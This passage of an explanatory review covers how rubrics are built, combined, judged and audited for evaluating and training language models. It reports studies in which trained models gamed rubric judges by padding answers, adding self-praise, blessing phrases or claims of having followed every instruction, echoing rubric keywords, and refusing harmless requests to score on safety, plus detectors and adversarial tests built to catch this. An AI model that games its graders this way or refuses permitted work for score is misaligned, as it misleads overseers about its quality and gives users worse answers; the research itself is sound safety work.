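Some criteria should count only if the answer also meets another criterion. Answer A gets two points for saying that the Earth's halves take turns having summer, even though it gives the wrong reason, that they take turns being nearer to the Sun. If those points also required the right reason, Answer A's score would fall from 3 to 1.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes a general version of this. For each question, it builds a graph of the dependencies among the criteria and adjusts each criterion's score according to the graph before adding the scores up. This is more precise than a gate because a failure affects only the criteria that depend on it. But somebody has to draw the graph, and a wrong link would cancel credit an answer deserved.

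### How much does the rule matter?

The evidence on how to combine criteria conflicts. *From Structure to Validity* kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and compared a flat list with a hierarchy, each with and without Shen and colleagues' correction for overlap. None of the changes helped consistently, and the paper concludes that the design of the criteria matters more than how they are combined.

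*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found large differences after training a small model on the same medical criteria under different rules. It tested the results on physicians' criteria that the training had not used:

| Rule during training | Score on the physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with other weights | 25.3 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 |
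| One overall rating after reading all the criteria | 36.7 |

All four are well below the 54.1 the model scored before training. New weights made no difference here either, so the two papers' results may be more consistent than their conclusions suggest. Adjusting the weights in a sum seems to have little effect, while a rule that stops easily met criteria from making up for failures on important ones can have a larger effect, at least when a model is training on the score. The advantage also depends on the task. On research questions where breadth is a goal, models trained with the paper's grouped rubrics did slightly worse than those trained with a sum.

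### When the rubric doesn't settle a conflict

The overall rating in the last row did as well as any rule, but it leaves the judge to decide how much each criterion matters. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which that decision determines the verdict. Someone asks how to get to campus. One answer mentions walking and the bus and compares their costs, and the other recommends one of them in a few words. The rubric has four criteria, and each answer meets a different two. With weights of 0.35 on each of the first answer's criteria and 0.15 on each of the second's, the first wins by 0.70 to 0.30. With the weights reversed, the second wins by the same margin. Without weights, the rubric doesn't favor either answer.

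When criteria conflict and the rubric doesn't say how to weigh them, a judge that picks a winner adds its own value judgment. Pan and colleagues call this silent value completion if the judge doesn't state the trade-off it used. A rubric with published weights and a formula avoids this problem because anyone can see the trade-off and object to it.

In the main test, the judges had to choose an answer by dominance, meaning that it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If the answers were equal on every criterion, the judge had to report a tie. If each was better on something, the judge had to reply that the comparison was undetermined. The prompt forbade the judges from using majority voting or inventing weights. It also listed which answer was better on each of five criteria, so the judges didn't have to read the answers.

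Six open-weight models, with reasoning switched off where they had it, handled all 2,566 cases of dominance and all 289 ties correctly. On the 1,345 conflicts, they still picked a winner in 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B) of cases. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, only 577 of the 2,233 original picks, about a quarter, stayed with the same answer. All 577 went to the answer that was better on more criteria, which is the majority rule that the prompt had banned. The other picks changed or disappeared, and GLM-4-9B often chose whichever answer came first.

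The prompt contained the rule, so these are judge errors, not rubric faults. Reasoning nearly eliminated them, leaving 2 violations in 9,720 judgments by three models. A test that left out the rule is closer to ordinary rubric use. In that test, GPT-6.1-sol read the answers themselves, picked a winner in 176 of 400 judgments on conflicts, and stated no trade-off in 119 of those. With the rule in the prompt, it never picked a winner. The output format also changed, so the rule may not explain the whole difference, but the rule still needs to be stated even with a stronger judge.

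Comparing a judge's choices with people's can fail to show that the judge is only counting criteria. In HUMAINE, a dataset in which people rated pairs of AI systems on four criteria and also named an overall winner, 723 comparisons with a winner had three criteria favouring one side and the fourth favouring the other. The person chose the side with three in 695 of them, or 96%. A judge that counted criteria would agree with people equally often on these comparisons, and that high agreement could hide the fact that it would overrule anyone who thinks safety outweighs the other three criteria.

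Disagreement with people can be misleading too. Pan and colleagues used a program to apply the dominance rule to human ratings of answers on three criteria. The program contradicted a person's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it used that person's own ratings, and in 28.8% when it used the average ratings of three other people. It followed the rule perfectly both times, so the extra disagreement came from the ratings.

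Dominance alone leaves about 22% of comparisons in HUMAINE undecided. A rubric writer can settle some of them by setting limits on the weights. Requiring each of the four criteria to count for between 20% and 40% of the total weight raised the share of decided comparisons from 78.0% to 80.5%. The new decisions, which depend on these assumed limits, contradicted the person's choice more often than the old ones did (3.9% against 0.9%).

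The dominance rule would leave even Answers A and B unranked, because Answer A covers the change of seasons and Answer B doesn't. The writer can settle this without exact weights by declaring that the right reason for summer counts at least as much as the change of seasons. Answer B then wins under every remaining weighting, because it also uses plainer words and avoids the false reason.

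## What happens when a model is trained against a faulty rubric

So far the seasons rubric has ranked a few fixed answers, so a fault in it could do only limited damage. Training changes the answers in response to the scores.

Suppose one answer in a hundred is padded to meet the criterion "at least five facts", which was worth two of the 12 points in the original draft, and the answers are otherwise equally good. In a one-off evaluation, the padding raises the average score by less than 0.002. In training, a difference in reward of $\Delta r$ multiplies the odds of an answer by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, according to the formula given earlier for the best compromise. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the extra 2/12 multiplies the odds by 28, so padded answers go from 1% to 22%. With $\beta$ at 0.02, which lets the model change more, they reach 98%.

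A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), can also exaggerate small differences. It samples a group of answers to the same question and standardises their rewards:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

The larger $A_i$ is, the more the update favours answer $i$. If 15 answers tie and the sixteenth scores higher only because it adds "according to NASA", its $A_i$ is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, however few points the criterion is worth. Its $A_i$ would be the same if it scored higher because it alone included a correct explanation.

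Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its training score while getting worse at what the score was meant to measure. The model can do this by exploiting the judge's errors or the rubric's faults, and it is hard to tell which from the score alone.

### The Scale AI experiment

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured the two separately. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. In each field, one run used a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

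Three frontier models that took no part in the training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the answers. They used the same rubrics and formula as the training judge, so any gap between their scores and its scores came from the judging.

To track judge errors, the researchers tested the model on 300 questions every 25 training steps and looked at the criteria for which it had just started to get credit. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three reference judges reject:

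$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, about two thirds of the new credit in medicine was undeserved. For models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with the same judge, this share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

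Part of that rise may come from chance rather than hacking. Some verdicts change randomly from one test to the next, and these changes make up more of the new credit as real improvements become rarer. The strong judge's rate may also include ordinary disagreement. On a separate set of medical answers, GPT-OSS-120B matched human experts about as well as the three reference judges did. It scored 80.2 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure, and they scored 79.7 to 80.9, so it isn't clear which was right when they differed. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, at 76.3.

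Training with the weak judge still improved the model overall. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. (The paper says the model lost 25% of its gain, but these scores imply about 20%.) With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

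### How the judges were fooled

The four runs produced 53,447 cases of undeserved credit. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups:

| Judge error | Share of cases | Example with the seasons rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Credits a bundled criterion that the answer only partly meets | 36.0% | Accepts "tilted" when the criterion asks for the tilt and the yearly orbit |
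| Credits something the answer doesn't state | 34.6% | Infers from "in December that is the southern half" that the northern half has its turn in June |
| Matches too loosely | 29.4% | Accepts "the tilt brings us nearer to the Sun" because it is about the tilt |

The middle group includes answers that imply the required claim (17.9% of all cases) and answers that state it but omit a required reason or qualification (16.6%). The second kind is striking because the judge has instructions to reject an answer that misses any part of a bundled criterion. Where the parts deserve separate credit, splitting the criterion therefore looks safer than relying on an instruction.

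The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but each of the three groups made up nearly the same share of the errors under both judges and throughout training. The model seems to have found more errors of the same kinds to exploit. The sorting may exaggerate this similarity, since GPT-5.4 was told to describe the logical structure of each error and leave out its subject matter.

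### A warning sign without a second judge

Three frontier judges are expensive to run throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper check, the self-internalization gap. They show the model the rubric, have it write ten answers to each question, and calculate how probable the same model finds those answers with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta=\text{average of }(\ell_{\text{without}}-\ell_{\text{with}})$$

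Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. Within each run, the gap correlated with the reference judges' score at 0.91 to 0.97. When the weak judge was used for training, the gap and the reference judges' score both peaked in mid-training, while the weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end.

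The gap can therefore show when to stop training with a weak judge, but it can't reveal a fault in the rubric. If the rubric rewards padding, the model pads its answers when shown the rubric, and the gap closes as the model learns to pad them without it.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

To look for rubric faults, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical model's answers to 500 questions with those of the model trained with the strong judge. The three frontier judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but then preferred the original on 78.4% when they chose without it.

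The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included. A language model sorted the rubrics' 12,956 criteria into presence-based ones, which an answer meets by including something, and absence-based ones, which it meets by avoiding an error or other undesirable content. Presence-based criteria had 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria had 8.6%, while the rest fitted neither group. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share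 for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

A RubricHub rubric printed in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how training against a faulty rubric makes answers longer. The question is at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common elbow injury, and one sentence could answer it. The rubric's 16 criteria include requirements for a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and two synonyms for the injury, each used twice. Only two criteria call for a brief answer that keeps to the age range.

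A rubric can have a high share of presence-based criteria without being faulty. About half the weight in the medical rubrics was for specific statements, which good answers need. Problems arise when adding text can gain points but hardly ever lose any. In the seasons rubric, an answer can earn eight points for content but also lose up to five for the wrong hemisphere, the false reason for summer and excessive length, so 38% of the weight is absence-based by the same method of counting.

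The growth in factual errors has a similar explanation. When the answers to a question met more presence-based criteria, they also contained more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the proportion of incorrect claims hardly changed (−0.01). Errors thus apparently increased because the answers contained more claims, with little change in accuracy per claim. The extra errors could still harm a patient who acts on them.

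### How strong is this evidence?

The judging "without a rubric" still used a partial one. The prompt listed five qualities, described points on the scale for each, and included an instruction to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Long answers could lose points for concision and relevance, and also for correctness, because three or four wrong claims meant a 3 on that scale, however many claims were right. The preference for the original model is therefore partly a result of the prompt. Someone who wanted a thorough answer might have chosen differently, and no patients or doctors compared the two models in the study.

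Mahmoud and colleagues say that their evidence on presence-based criteria is correlational. They didn't train a second model on rubrics with more penalties, which would have tested the explanation directly. They also trained each configuration only once, so chance could account for some of the differences.

They repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where overall quality dropped by only 0.24 points instead of 1.02. Judges without the rubric preferred the original model in 57% of the comparisons decided by majority vote. They link the smaller effects to the greater weight that HealthBench's rubrics put on absence-based criteria. This can't explain the smaller drop in quality, because the trained model was the same and the judges who rated quality didn't see HealthBench's rubrics. A likelier reason is that the trained model's answers to these questions lengthened by a factor of only 1.7,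 instead of 2.8.

Training with a rubric doesn't always make answers longer. Rao and Callison-Burch trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on prompts with complex instructions, using an average of 7.4 expert-written criteria per prompt. On 81 validation prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while the average length fell from 1,097 to 733 tokens. The gain in score may be slightly inflated because they used the same 81 prompts to choose the best version of the model. The result suggests that the criteria, or the kind of task, determine whether a model learns to pad its answers.

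### Other tricks that models learn

Those prompts came from *AdvancedIF* (2025), which presents a benchmark for following complex instructions and a method of training on rubrics. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, models in that work learned to fool the judge with stray artefacts and long evaluations of their own answers. A hypothetical example is a closing paragraph declaring that the answer has followed every instruction. The remedy was to add criteria that penalise such tricks, but this works only for tricks somebody has already noticed.

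Other projects have reported long-windedness, self-praise and a flattering tone. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites several papers together for these tricks, including *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang et al., 2025), but doesn't specify which paper reported which trick.

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, sort such behaviour into three types. A model may add words to seem complete, repeat the rubric's key phrases without doing what they describe, or satisfy one criterion at the expense of another, for instance by refusing harmless requests to score well on safety. The survey presents these types as a synthesis of the literature and doesn't measure how common each one is.

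### Planting a known bias

A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to say which one a model has exploited. Wang and colleagues planted a single, known bias instead. Their test environment, CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), uses two judges. One scores the answer against the rubric, and the other only checks for a planted feature. The model trains on the combined score

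$$r=r_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The researchers record the clean score separately, so they can see when the two diverge. Although CHERRL simulates a biased judge, a rubric with one extra criterion for a surface feature would produce the same kind of sum.

They planted four features: certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. For each one, they trained Qwen3-4B on a set of instructions and on HealthBench's medical conversations. In six of the eight runs, the model learned the trick, and the combined score kept rising while the clean score fell or levelled off:

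| Planted feature | Data | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Medical | 68 | 1.02 |
| Certain words | Medical | 91 | 0.91 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Fixed format | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how often successful and unsuccessful answers had the feature during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model discovers a trick sooner if the trick tends to occur in good answers, because training reinforces both together. There were only six runs, and the trick in both of the late ones was self-praise, so something else about self-praise could explain the pattern. Rubric writers often choose a surface feature because good answers tend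 to have it. If Wang and colleagues are right, a model would learn to exploit those features first.

Once hacking had begun, most tricks spread quickly, but the fixed format did not. When asked directly for each feature, the model produced the fixed format in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%. Tricks that the model performs less reliably therefore seem to spread more slowly, even when the reward is the same.

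Training with a bonus for self-praise did the most damage. It lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4. This kind of damage may not show up on a general benchmark. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to varied requests, the model that had learned self-praise on the instruction data scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without the bias.

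Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking in training logs without seeing the clean score. It compares answers from different stages of training and checks for suspected hacks with short programs. The better of its two versions estimated when hacking began in the six runs with an average error of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which assessed each stage separately, missed all three medical cases. Comparing stages helps because a blessing at the end of one late answer may just look polite, but it is easy to recognize as a trick when hundreds of late answers end with the same blessing and the early ones don't.

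### Hiding part of the rubric

Rubric Dropout, a method from Yang and colleagues, tries to reduce the reward a model gets from tricks without rewriting any criteria. At each training step, it ignores a random subset of the criteria, typically 30% or 50%, and calculates the reward from the rest. It scores all answers to a question against the same reduced rubric at that step, so their scores remain comparable. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

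On average, dropout only shrinks an answer's lead over the others, and GRPO's standardisation removes the difference in scale. What remains is noise. If the method drops each criterion independently with probability $f$, the variance of the lead of answer $i$ is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_{ik}^2$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $\delta_{ik}$ is how far the answer's verdict on it differs from the group's average. Take two answers that both lead the group by four points, one of them through a single four-point criterion and the other through four one-point criteria. With half the criteria dropped, each keeps an average lead of two points, but the variance is 4 for the first answer and 1 for the second. Dropout therefore makes it harder to learn a trick that depends on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a demonstrated mechanism.

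However, the method doesn't distinguish tricks from valuable skills. In the seasons rubric, it would drop the criterion for giving the correct cause of summer as often as any other. It also can't add a penalty that the rubric lacks.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' answers to questions from other benchmarks, HealthBench's hard subset for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The table gives these independent scores, averaged over steps 400 to 600 except for the peak:

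| Model and field | Peak, no dropout | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Without dropout, every model lost much of its quality after the peak, although GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising. In science, the 8B model's late answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all of them hit the length limit.

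Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The peak column suggests that stopping training near the peak works better. For the 8B model in science, the best score without dropout was about ten points above the late average with half the criteria dropped. Luck may have inflated the highest of 30 readings, but it would hardly explain a gap that large. To stop near the peak, developers need a way to tell when it has passed, such as occasional grading by a stronger judge. Dropout gives some protection when they have no such check.

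The gains in medicine may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues did only one training run in nearly every setting, but they trained the 4B medical model twice with half the criteria dropped. It averaged 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The table shows the better run. The 8B model's gains in science are more convincing because they are large, at six to seven points.

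A second version, Block Dropout, handles duplicate criteria by grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping or keeping each group as a whole. Under ordinary dropout, if each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both copies of a duplicated one disappear together only 25% of the time, so a trick that exploits them is usually still rewarded. Block Dropout raised the late averages by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. The largest gain again comes from the 4B medical model, which had two runs of each version. Block Dropout scored higher than ordinary dropout in the later runs (25.9 to 23.1) but lower in the earlier ones (25.1 to 26.2).

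### Would a better judge be enough?

A better judge prevents much of the damage. In the Scale AI experiment, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The main obstacle is cost. GPT-OSS-120B was substantially more expensive to run than GPT-4o-mini, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

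But no judge can correct a rubric by applying it accurately, as the draft rubric on the seasons showed. A better judge can even reward padding more reliably, because a careless one would sometimes miss the fifth fact. In the strong-judge science run, which had the smallest drop in quality, the trained model still won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model when the judge didn't see the rubric.

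It is uncertain how much of the remaining loss comes from the rubric. The estimate depends on Mahmoud and colleagues' judging prompt, which favoured short answers. CHERRL changes the judge's preferences but not the rubric, and Rubric Dropout used only the weak training judge, so neither measures the rubric's share of the loss. The most direct evidence is the earlier result from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where a model trained on grouped medical criteria did better than one trained on their weighted sum. A fuller test would use the same strong judge to train one model on the original rubric and another on a version with more penalties. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a similar test as a next step.

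These experiments also used models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Shan and Shao report that the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 appear to use rubric-like criteria in training or preparing data, but have published only some of the details. A larger model may be better at doing what a rubric's authors intended, but also at finding what else the rubric rewards.

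## Auditing a rubric before it is used

The original draft of the seasons rubric looks reasonable until someone uses it to score Answers A and B. An audit tries to bring out such surprises before anyone compares or trains models with the rubric. It can have five steps, and each can miss faults that another finds:

| Step | Faults it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read each criterion against the fault list | Vague, bundled, duplicate, ungrounded and missing criteria | How much a fault changes the scores |
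| Have several people or judges score the same answers | Wording that they read differently | A fault that they all apply in the same way, such as a required keyword |
| Score answers of known quality | Strict wording, surface features, errors that cost nothing, bad weights | Faults that none of the chosen answers triggers |
| Reword the criteria and score again | Unclear boundaries | A clear criterion for the wrong thing |
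| Compare with judgments made without the rubric | Missing criteria, bad weights, rewards for padding | Which of the two judgments is right |

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) is a framework from Amazon for auditing and repairing rubrics. It includes similar tests, which cover a rubric's structure, reliability, fit with human preferences, and robustness against answers written to exploit it. The paper's rubrics are meant for many different prompts, but most of the tests would also work on a rubric for a single task.

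### Reading the criteria

Reading the rubric comes first because it requires no scoring. The auditor should list the task's requirements before opening the rubric, since an independent list makes gaps in the rubric easier to notice.

Roy and colleagues' structure test has three models vote on five yes-or-no questions about each criterion. Does it measure a single behaviour? Are its conditions free of contradictions? Can a judge assess it from the prompt, the answer and any supplied material? Are the conditions for high and low scores concrete? Is it clear when the criterion applies?

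The question about contradictions covers a problem missing from RIFT's list, although RIFT's instructions to annotators mention a "self-contradictory" label. But the question applies to only one criterion at a time, so it would miss a rubric that limits an answer to 150 words in one criterion and requires 50 words on each of the four seasons in another.

### Asking a model to find the faults

One shortcut is to give a language model the list of faults and ask which ones a rubric has. Qi and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2 on 50 rubrics, using all eight faults in RIFT's April version, and the model identified no hackable rubrics. On the same rubrics, they also tried three indirect signals: how often four models agreed on which of two answers the rubric favoured, how often the weaker models agreed with GPT-5.2, and how much the rubric's score varied across four answers from the same model.

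The table gives F1 scores. The last column estimates the score an auditor would get by flagging every rubric, which is $2p/(1+p)$ if a share $p$ of rubrics has the fault. The estimates use the shares in the April sample.

| Fault | GPT-5.2 asked directly | Best indirect signal | Flagging every rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | 0.861 | 0.854 | 0.85 |
| Misaligned or rigid | 0.750 | 0.562 | 0.54 |
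| Missing criteria | 0.686 | 0.585 | 0.58 |
| Low signal | 0.667 | 0.525 | 0.49 |
| Non-atomic | 0.644 | 0.667 | 0.64 |
| Redundant criteria | 0.643 | 0.467 | 0.39 |
| Ungrounded verification | 0.444 | 0.717 | 0.62 |
| Hackable | 0.000 | 0.400 | 0.15 |

GPT-5.2 scored 0.861 for detecting subjective language, but flagging every rubric would do almost as well because nearly three quarters of them had this fault. GPT-5.2 was more useful for detecting misaligned, rigid and redundant criteria, but for ungrounded criteria it did worse than flagging everything.

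The indirect signals are weaker than they look, because Qi and colleagues chose each signal's threshold to maximize F1 on these same 50 rubrics. An uninformative signal could therefore still match the values in the last column, and several of the signals barely exceed them.

### The content validity ratio and other signals

For the later version, Qi and colleagues measured the criteria with 17 "quality signals", many of them borrowed from the design of tests and questionnaires. One is the content validity ratio (CVR), which C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975. A panel of $N$ experts votes on whether a criterion is essential to the task, and $n_e$ of them say yes:

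$$\text{CVR}=\frac{n_e-N/2}{N/2}$$

If four of five experts call a criterion essential, its ratio is (4 − 2.5)/2.5, or 0.6. The ratio is 1 when all of them do, −1 when none does, and 0 when an even-sized panel splits equally. Suppose five experts voted like this on the original seasons draft:

| Criterion | "Essential" votes | CVR |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and comprehensive | 4 | 0.6 |
| Easy to follow | 3 | 0.2 |
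| Uses the term "axial tilt" | 1 | −0.6 |
| At least five facts | 0 | −1.0 |
| All facts correct | 5 | 1.0 |
| The writer consulted a reliable source | 1 | −0.6 |

The mean ratio is −0.07, which suggests that the draft contains a lot the task doesn't need. But the criterion with the highest ratio is "all facts correct", which gives the judge nothing to check against, and the one with the next highest is both vague and bundled. Badly worded criteria can have high ratios because the ratio measures only whether a criterion asks for something important.

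A single ratio based on five votes is also weak evidence. If each expert voted by tossing a coin, the ratio would be 0.6 or more 19% of the time. An average over many criteria varies less if the votes are independent, but those of Qi and colleagues' simulated experts are not. Although their panel for a review of how paramedics handled suspected heart attacks included a cardiologist, a compliance officer and a document auditor, one model's blind spots could affect all of them.

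Domain mapping sorts criteria into core, adjacent, background, general and irrelevant, and reports the share of each. A rubric with few core criteria may measure the wrong thing. The relevance measures rate how closely each criterion relates to the task and average the ratings. A separate redundancy score measures how much the criteria repeat each other.

### Planting faults to test the signals

Qi and colleagues then tested whether the signals could identify a known fault. They took 60 expert-written rubrics and made 720 corrupted variants, each with one of eight kinds of fault. To make a criterion ungrounded, for instance, a model removed the expected answer but still required a check. In the seasons rubric, that would turn "says that the southern half has summer in December" into "names the correct half". Most of the analysis uses the 480 variants in which about half the criteria had the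 fault.

A simple classifier, trained on the signals from other tasks, correctly identified the planted fault in 75.0% of cases, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A strong language model that identified the fault directly from the rubrics was right in 56.7% of cases. The language model correctly labelled only 18% of the sound rubrics and none of the 60 ungrounded ones, while the classifier correctly labelled 78% of the ungrounded ones.

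These percentages come from slightly different tests. The classifier chose among eight faults, while the model could also answer "none" and had to judge the 60 sound rubrics too. If the 56.7% covers all 540 rubrics, the model classified roughly 61% of the faulty ones correctly. The "sound" rubrics were only those the researchers had not altered. Experts found faults in many human-written rubrics in the April sample, so some of the model's apparent false alarms may have been correct.

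A bigger problem is that the classifier used the difference between each variant and its clean original, and an auditor doesn't have the original. How much this matters depends on the fault. On average, bundled variants had 3.9 fewer criteria than their originals, variants with missing criteria had 7.3 fewer, and variants with duplicates had 7.3 more. These changes are easy to measure against the original, but an auditor who has only a finished rubric with 12 criteria can't tell that it should have 19.

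Hackable, rigid and misaligned criteria should be easier to find without the original rubric because they greatly lower the mean CVR. When Qi and colleagues compared altered rubrics with unaltered ones from any task, the altered rubric had the lower mean 87% of the time for hackable criteria, 85% for rigid ones and 82% for misaligned ones. The mean also fell further as more criteria were damaged, by about 0.16 for each additional tenth made hackable. An auditor could therefore compare a new rubric's mean with those of trusted rubrics for similar tasks, though this check would probably miss a rubric with only one or two bad criteria.

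Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced similar drops in the CVR, so the result isn't specific to GPT-5.5, but no human panel has confirmed it.

The relevance measure can mislead because a merged criterion looks more relevant than its parts. When Qi and colleagues merged pairs of criteria, average relevance rose by 1.5 standard deviations even though the rubrics got worse. A developer who rewarded a rubric generator for average relevance would train it to merge criteria. Qi and colleagues recommend always reporting the number of criteria next to the average.

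The redundancy score was more specific, responding only to duplicates, but it didn't rise as their number grew. A high score is therefore a reason to check for duplicates, but it can't be used to estimate how many there are.

### Several judges, the same answers

The next step is to have several people or models score the same answers and look at the criteria on which they disagree. *RubricEval*, a benchmark of 3,486 verdicts on single criteria, gives an idea of how far to trust their agreement. Four strong judges assessed each criterion, and two people labelled a sample of 506 difficult verdicts for comparison. When all four judges agreed, they were right 96.6% of the time. When they split, the majority was right only 69.5% of the time, and the best single judge 79.9%. An auditor should therefore send split verdicts to a person instead of counting votes.

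A criterion that judges all agree on may still not belong in the rubric. Disagreement doesn't prove that a criterion is badly worded either, since judges struggled with some of the criteria in *RubricEval* even though people had written or checked them. The benchmark's 1,452 hard items are those on which four judges remained divided but two other models agreed on a verdict after reading the judges' reasons. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy fell from 84.4% on the easy items to 56.0% on the hard ones, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, little better than guessing. On the same hard items, Gemini 3 Pro reached 83.0% and o3 84.8%, though o3's score may be inflated because it was one of the two models that settled the labels. People agreed with the benchmark's labels on 85% of a sample, so the best judges may be about as accurate as the labels allow.

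Disagreement between weak judges may disappear with better ones, so the auditor should try better judges before rewriting a criterion. *RubricEval* found that judges were more accurate when they considered one criterion at a time and when they reasoned explicitly. Doing both also reduced the differences between judges. If judges still disagree under those conditions, the criterion's wording is more likely to be the cause.

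The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same answers. Roy and colleagues had one judge compare 500 pairs of answers five times each. Depending on the rubric, at least one run differed from the majority on 14% to 38% of pairs. In a separate check on one of their own rubrics, about 60% of the verdicts that had seemed wrong came out right after repeated sampling, with no change to the rubric. An auditor who edited the criteria after every wrong verdict would mostly have been responding to random variation.

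The scores collected in this step can also reveal overlapping criteria. Roy and colleagues calculate a rubric's effective dimensionality, roughly the number of independent things it measures:

$$D=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big)$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the variation in scores along the $k$-th independent direction, computed from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Two unrelated criteria with equal variance give a $D$ of 2. If they correlate at 0.9, the shares are 0.95 and 0.05, and $D$ is 1.2. In one of Roy and colleagues' own rubrics, 20 criteria behaved like about 15 independent ones. A low value is a reason to inspect the criteria but not to delete them automatically, since sound criteria can also correlate.

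### Answers of known quality

To find faults that everyone applies consistently, the auditor needs answers whose order is already known. A fluent wrong answer and a plain right one are the most important pair. The original seasons draft gives them 10 and 4 points out of 12, so it fails at once. Other answers can target particular faults:

| Test answer | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|
| Right, in plain or unusual words | A criterion that is too strict |
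| Fluent, with a central error | Errors that cost too little |
| A good answer padded with repetition | Credit for length or counts |
| A good answer without its most important part | Bad weights, or credit for content that isn't there |
| A good answer and an excellent one | No criterion for what makes the difference |
| A blank page | Points for merely avoiding things |

Ideally, someone other than the rubric's writer should choose some of the test answers. The writer has probably already covered the mistakes they thought of while writing the criteria, and will think of the same ones again when writing test answers.

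Roy and colleagues make the search more systematic by having a model attack the rubric. The attacker reads a criterion and writes answers meant to score high on it while defeating its purpose. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 10. If the score is at least 7, a verifier that isn't shown the score decides whether the answer is an exploit. The verified fool rate is the share of the 500 attempts on each criterion that score at least 7 and are confirmed as exploits.

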